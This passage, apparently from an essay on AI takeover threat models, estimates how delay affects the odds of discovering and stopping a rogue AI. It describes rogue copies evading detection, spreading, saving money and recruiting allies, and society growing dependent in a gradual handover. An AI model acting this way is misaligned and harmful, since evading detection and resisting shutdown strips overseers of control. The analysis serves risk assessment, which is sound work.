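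These figures hold only if the AI gets no better at hiding. *The AI Risk Spectrum* warns that copies which evade detection will outlast the others, so the survivors become harder to find. If q started at 10% and halved every four weeks, the chance of discovery would never rise above about 56%, however long the delay lasted. The first weeks of delay would add much more to that chance than the later ones.

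Discovering the AI also helps only if people then act on it. If officials who discover the AI have a 50% chance of stopping it, the 72% chance of discovery in the table becomes a 36% chance of stopping it. In a willing handover, there may be nothing hidden to discover. Everyone can see that AI runs the power grid, but people would still have to agree that this is dangerous and pay to reverse it. If the chance of that were 5%, the same 72% would give a less than 4% chance of reversal.

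Delay can help somewhat even if nobody notices the takeover. Meanwhile, owners keep patching machines, hospitals install backup power, and researchers may learn how to make AI systems safer. But the AI can use the same months to save money, recruit allies and spread its copies over more places, and METR expected rogue deployments to become much more robust over a similar period. In a handover, the economy also becomes more dependent on AI each year, so if the delay doesn't lead to detection, people could end up less able to act than they were at the start.
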